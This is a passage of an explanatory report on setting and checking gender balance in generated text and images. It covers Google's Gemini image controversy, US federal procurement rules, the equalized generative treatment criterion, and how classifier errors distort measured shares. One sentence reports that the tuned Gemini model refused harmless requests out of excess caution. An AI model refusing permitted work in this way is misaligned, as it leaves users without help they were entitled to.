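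For qualities that cannot be reduced to a list, such as tone or style, Arabi and colleagues suggest describing the target with example texts and replacing exact matches with a measure of similarity. Each rollout's reward would be twice the difference between its average similarity to the examples and its average similarity to the other rollouts. They have not tested this method. Its effect on the gender balance of the outputs would depend on the similarity measure, since two biographies of chemists may count as almost identical even when one is about a woman and the other about a man.

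## Choosing the target and checking that it is met

The training methods described so far can steer a model towards almost any mix of outputs a developer specifies, including one that does not suit the request. In February 2024, Google withdrew part of a product because it generated images showing a range of people where a range was wrong. Anyone who balances texts must also decide which mix to aim for and which requests it should apply to.

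### Google's pictures of people

Google's chatbot Gemini began generating pictures of people at the start of that month, using the image model Imagen 2. Within three weeks, users were posting its pictures of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024). The Verge's *Google apologizes for “missing the mark” after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024) reports that a request for "a US senator from the 1800s" returned what appeared to be Black and Native American women. No woman served in the Senate until 1922. Gemini also often failed to show white people when users asked for them.

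Google apologised on 21 February and stopped Gemini from generating images of people the next day (The Star, *Google suspends Gemini AI chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people*, 2024). Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests.

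Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the responses "completely unacceptable" in a memo to staff that promised new product guidelines, better launch procedures and more testing (Albergotti, 2024, *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*). That August, Google again let users generate pictures of people, using a newer image model and at first only for paying users writing in English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions improved evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs.

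Google did not explain how the tuning worked or whether it aimed for any particular shares. Writing in TIME, Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team before the company fired her, inferred from the pictures that Gemini probably had a component for showing darker skin tones. She blamed a "one size fits all" approach. In her view, which fits Raghavan's account, Google had foreseen that ordinary scenes might contain too many white people but had not thought about requests for historical scenes.

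The pictures show two different faults. A picture of a Black soldier in a 1943 German uniform is misleading on its own, so a tester could have caught it without counting anything. The other complaint was about the mix of pictures, since a single picture of a Black American woman is accurate. A former Google employee had asked for "an American woman", among other things, and appeared to get almost only women of colour. If that was typical, the tuning had overshot even where a range was appropriate, but a few screenshots chosen by critics can't establish a proportion.

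The simplest remedy for the biography generator was to have software choose "about a woman" or "about a man" at random before each request. Doing this for every prompt would repeat Google's mistake, and half the requests for a nineteenth-century senator would produce a woman. The software first has to determine whether the request leaves the gender open, so the developer needs a conditional constraint, whose target varies with the request, as in these examples.

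| Request | Suitable share of women | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A story about a woman lawyer | 100% | The user has chosen |
| A biography of a US senator from the 1800s | 0% | No woman had yet served |
| 1,000 profiles of American lawyers for piloting a survey | 41% | The profiles stand for real lawyers |
| A story about a lawyer | Disputed | Nothing in the request settles it |

### Targets for an open request

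Most experiments on gender balance, including those by Khalifa and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues, aimed for parity. A lawyer in a children's story is fictional, so making the character a woman doesn't misstate any facts. If people form beliefs about professions from the examples they see, there is also little reason to repeat today's imbalance in stories for children.

Parity, however, depends on the choice of categories. An even split seems natural for two genders. With five ethnic groups, parity would give each 20% regardless of its size, and dividing one group in two would raise its combined share to 33%.

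Labour statistics avoid that difficulty because they already specify the shares. Anyone can check them, and the developer does not have to impose a personal ideal. Jiang and colleagues used them as one of their two targets. One objection is that they carry existing inequality into fiction, where nothing requires it. They also differ between countries and years, which story requests seldom specify. Official tables do not cover broad roles such as bosses, or animal characters such as bears.

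Even "the real share" can mean several things, including a group's share of the population and its share of a dataset. Women are about half of the population but only about 25% of the subjects in the Wikipedia dataset used in *Equalized Generative Treatment* (Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec, 2026). A model that matched this dataset perfectly would write about roughly three men for every woman. The paper calls reproducing a dataset's shares "matching generative odds" and calls parity "equalized generative odds".

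Another option is to let users choose, since they know what the text is for. This works only when the request states a choice. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that, and hardly anyone disagrees. But a pupil who asks for a biography of a scientist has no reason to mention gender, so the model still needs a default.

The remaining option is to set no target. The US government supports this option, at least for its own purchases. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Donald Trump signed in July, treats "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a form of ideological distortion. It cites the pictures of the pope and the Founding Fathers without naming Gemini. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models whose developers have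 not deliberately built in ideological judgments, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

The best argument for this position is that a hidden target replaces the user's judgement with the developer's, and the Gemini pictures show how bad the results can be. It is less clear how the order applies to a story about a lawyer. A target of an even split might count as manipulation, or a developer might comply by disclosing it, since the order allows developers to be transparent by publishing their specifications and evaluations.

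A model without a target still produces some mix of outputs, which can be as one-sided as the worker profiles that van der Linden and colleagues collected, although probably nobody chose that result. Genevieve Smith (2026) argues in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* that the administration's claim to neutrality is itself an ideological position, because it treats attempts to reduce bias as interference. A Stanford paper quoted in FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* (2025) calls true political neutrality in AI "theoretically and practically impossible".

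Officials have since had to turn the order into contract terms. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget director, set out how agencies should apply it. In autumn 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, published a standard clause that drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" almost everywhere. It still allows models to be tested for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop in *‘Hallelujah’* that she did not know exactly what that meant.

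MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* explains that new Defense Department guidance gives contractors 15 business days to answer a written notice about outputs that seem to break the rules. This procedure suits faults that a single output can prove, such as a picture of a female pope. But if a model gave every engineer the same gender, the fault could go unnoticed for years unless someone counted genders across many outputs.

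For an open request, some target seems better than none, but people often argue over its exact value more than it warrants. If a developer accepts anything from 35% to 65% women among fictional lawyers, that range includes both parity and the actual share among American lawyers. For chefs, 23% of whom are women, the developer would still have to choose between parity and the actual share.

### Texts that state no gender

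A target of half women doesn't specify the gender of the other half. A hundred biographies of 50 women, 10 men and 40 people of unstated gender would meet it, although women outnumber men five to one. Requiring equal numbers of women and men instead would allow 5 of each and 90 people of unstated gender. To rule out both results, the developer has to set a share, or at least a limit, for every category, including "unstated".

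*Equalized Generative Treatment* defines its groups mathematically so that every text belongs to exactly one. In practice, Vérine and colleagues used a program that counts words such as "he" and "she" and labels each text with the more frequent gender, but leaves ties and unclear cases unassigned.

Such a program can't count non-binary people. It would normally leave a biography unassigned if the text refers to its subject as "they", but if the text also mentions the subject's mother and "her" career, the program would label the subject a woman. The usual targets don't help much either. Equal shares for three categories would make a third of all characters non-binary, while statistics that record only women and men contain no figure to match. A developer could reasonably choose a small share, or require only that the model sometimes write about non-binary people.

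Even when a text leaves the gender unstated, readers may supply one themselves, and in the animal survey mentioned earlier it was usually male.

### Equal shares and unequal quality

A generator can write about women half the time and still write about them worse than about men. Vérine and colleagues propose a criterion for this, equalized generative treatment (EGT). Let P_a be the distribution of real texts about group a, and Q_a the distribution of the model's texts about that group. The criterion uses a divergence D, which can be KL divergence or another measure from the same family. A model satisfies EGT with tolerance δ if, for every two groups a and b,

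|D(P_a, Q_a) − D(P_b, Q_b)| ≤ δ

The groups' shares do not appear in this formula, because each divergence compares only texts within one group. Vérine and colleagues prove that correct shares do not guarantee equal treatment. In their simplest example, a model has exactly the right shares and an average divergence of 1, but the divergence is 0.02 for one group and 1.98 for the other.

Their experiments measure precision, the percentage of generated items that resemble real ones, and recall, the percentage of real items that resemble something the model generates. Low precision means implausible outputs, and low recall means too little variety. To show that overall figures can miss differences between groups, the researchers took generated photographs of faces and degraded only the men's, adding noise to some and replacing others with copies. Overall recall was 60%, the same as for a set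 with mild damage to both groups, but it was 91% among women and 1.5% among men.

Differences also appeared without deliberate damage. The researchers tested small Llama and Gemma models on short biographies in the style of Wikipedia. To compare generated biographies with real ones, they used another model to turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. For the larger Llama model, precision, which measures how plausible the generated biographies are, was 78% for women and 53% for men. Recall, which measures how much of the variety in real biographies the generated ones cover, was 72% for women and 87% for men.

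An exponential tilt towards women would preserve this difference, so a narrow selection of women's biographies would stay narrow and readers would see more of it.

To reduce the gaps, Vérine and colleagues used min-max training, which minimises the largest divergence among the groups. At each step the software updates separate running averages of the training loss for women's and men's biographies, then trains only on the group with the higher average. The table gives the gaps between women and men in percentage points.

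| Model | Precision gap, before | Precision gap, after | Recall gap, before | Recall gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 21.2 | 19.6 | 11.5 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 25.4 | 22.3 | 15.1 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3, base version | 20.9 | 19.1 | 12.1 | 11.7 |
| Gemma 3, instruction-tuned | 22.3 | 21.7 | 6.5 | 6.3 |

Every gap shrank, but most only slightly. Giving more weight to the rarer group's examples did nearly as well, reducing seven of the eight gaps. The paper also combines precision and recall into one score, but differently for biographies and faces. For biographies, it adds the precision gap and the recall gap. For faces, it adds each group's precision and recall first and then compares the groups, which lets an advantage in one offset a disadvantage in the other. When the biography gaps are calculated the way the paper does it for faces, the gap for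 the smallest Llama model grew from 9.7 to 11.8 points under min-max training, and the other three shrank by at most 1.3.

A gap can also close because quality falls for the better-served group. For one of the face models, min-max training reduced the recall gap from 4.2 points to 0.2, but recall fell for both groups, from 91.7% to 86.6% for men and from 87.5% to 86.4% for women. A model that treats every group equally badly still satisfies EGT. Vérine and colleagues acknowledge that the method redistributes errors. They also prove that a model with the right shares and equal treatment can't have an overall divergence much lower than the lowest attainable for the hardest group. A developer should therefore set a minimum quality for each group as well as a maximum gap.

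High precision does not guarantee accuracy either. In one biography in the paper, a baseball pitcher was in the starting rotation "for only 18 of his 17 seasons".

### What a classifier's errors do to the count

Developers can't read thousands of biographies, so they rely on a classifier to count how many are about women. Vérine and colleagues call their pronoun counter perfect in one part of their paper and noisy in another. They don't give an error rate, although small errors can matter a good deal.

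Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of the biographies of women and labels 2% of the biographies of men as women's. If q is the true share of women, it reports

0.90·q + 0.02·(1 − q) = 0.02 + 0.88·q

The classifier measures a share of 46% when the true share is 50%, and 50% when the true share is 54.5%. A developer who knows both error rates can correct the measured share by subtracting 0.02 and dividing by 0.88.

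If a classifier mislabels each gender at the same rate, the errors cancel when the true split is even. With 10% of each gender mislabelled, a true share of 50% is still measured as 50%, but a true share of 7.4% is measured as 15.9%. A test on balanced data can therefore make a classifier look more reliable than it will be on a model whose outputs are skewed.

The error rates may also differ between professions. If the classifier recognises 95% of women nurses but only 80% of women engineers, and mislabels 2% of men in both professions, a measured share of 50% women in each would mean a true share of 51.6% among the nurses and 61.5% among the engineers. The developer would need to check a sample from each profession by hand to discover this.

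### How many texts to count

Even with a perfect classifier, a sample only estimates the model's true share. The number of independent texts needed to estimate a share q to within a margin m, at 95% confidence, is about

1.96²·q·(1 − q) / m²

For a share near 50% and a margin of three percentage points, this gives about 1,070 texts. A margin of one point would require about 9,600. Correcting for the imperfect classifier above also magnifies the sampling error, so keeping the three-point margin requires about 1,380 texts, even if the classifier's error rates are known exactly.

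A conditional constraint requires a sample of this size for each type of prompt. Jiang and colleagues studied 39 occupations, which would require about 42,000 texts. They used 100 answers per occupation, which gave a margin of about ten points for each. Chen and colleagues used 75 stories per occupation, for a margin of about 11 points, and Smith and colleagues counted 2,048, for a margin of 2.2 points. Averages over many occupations are more precise, but they can't show that a particular occupation is balanced. With 40 prompt types, about two estimates will miss by more than their stated margin by chance.

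Rare categories need narrower margins. For a target of 1% non-binary characters, a margin of three points is too wide to distinguish the target from zero. Confirming the share to within 0.3 points would take about 4,200 texts.

### Training on the classifier's mistakes

A larger sample doesn't correct the classifier's own errors, and training can make them worse. Suppose 7.4% of the generator's biographies are about women at the start, and the developer uses the same classifier to train it until 50% are classified as being about women. The correction formula would give an estimated true share of 54.5%, but an exponential tilt would actually produce 39.5%.

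The formula fails because it assumes that the classifier's error rates stay the same, but the tilt raises the probability of every text labelled "woman", whether or not the label is right. Before training, the classifier labels 8.5% of the biographies as women's: 6.7% are about women and 1.9% are about men. The classifier mislabels only 2% of the men's biographies, but most biographies are about men. Training makes both groups nearly six times as common.

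| Biographies | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Women, labelled as women | 6.7% | 39.1% |
| Men, labelled as women | 1.9% | 10.9% |
| Women, labelled as men | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Men, labelled as men | 90.7% | 49.6% |

The classifier now mislabels 18% of the men instead of 2%, but the measured share of women would still be exactly 50%. A real policy might not follow the tilt exactly. If it learned only to start more biographies with a woman's name, the true share of women could be closer to 54.5%.

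The developer can detect this problem before training by reading a few hundred of the base model's texts that the classifier labels as being about women. In this example, 22% of them would be about men. Aiming for 64% of texts to be labelled as about women would bring the true share to about 50%, but it would make mislabelled texts about men even more common, so improving the classifier is the better remedy. After training, the developer needs people to label a fresh sample, because the error rates measured on the base model no longer apply.
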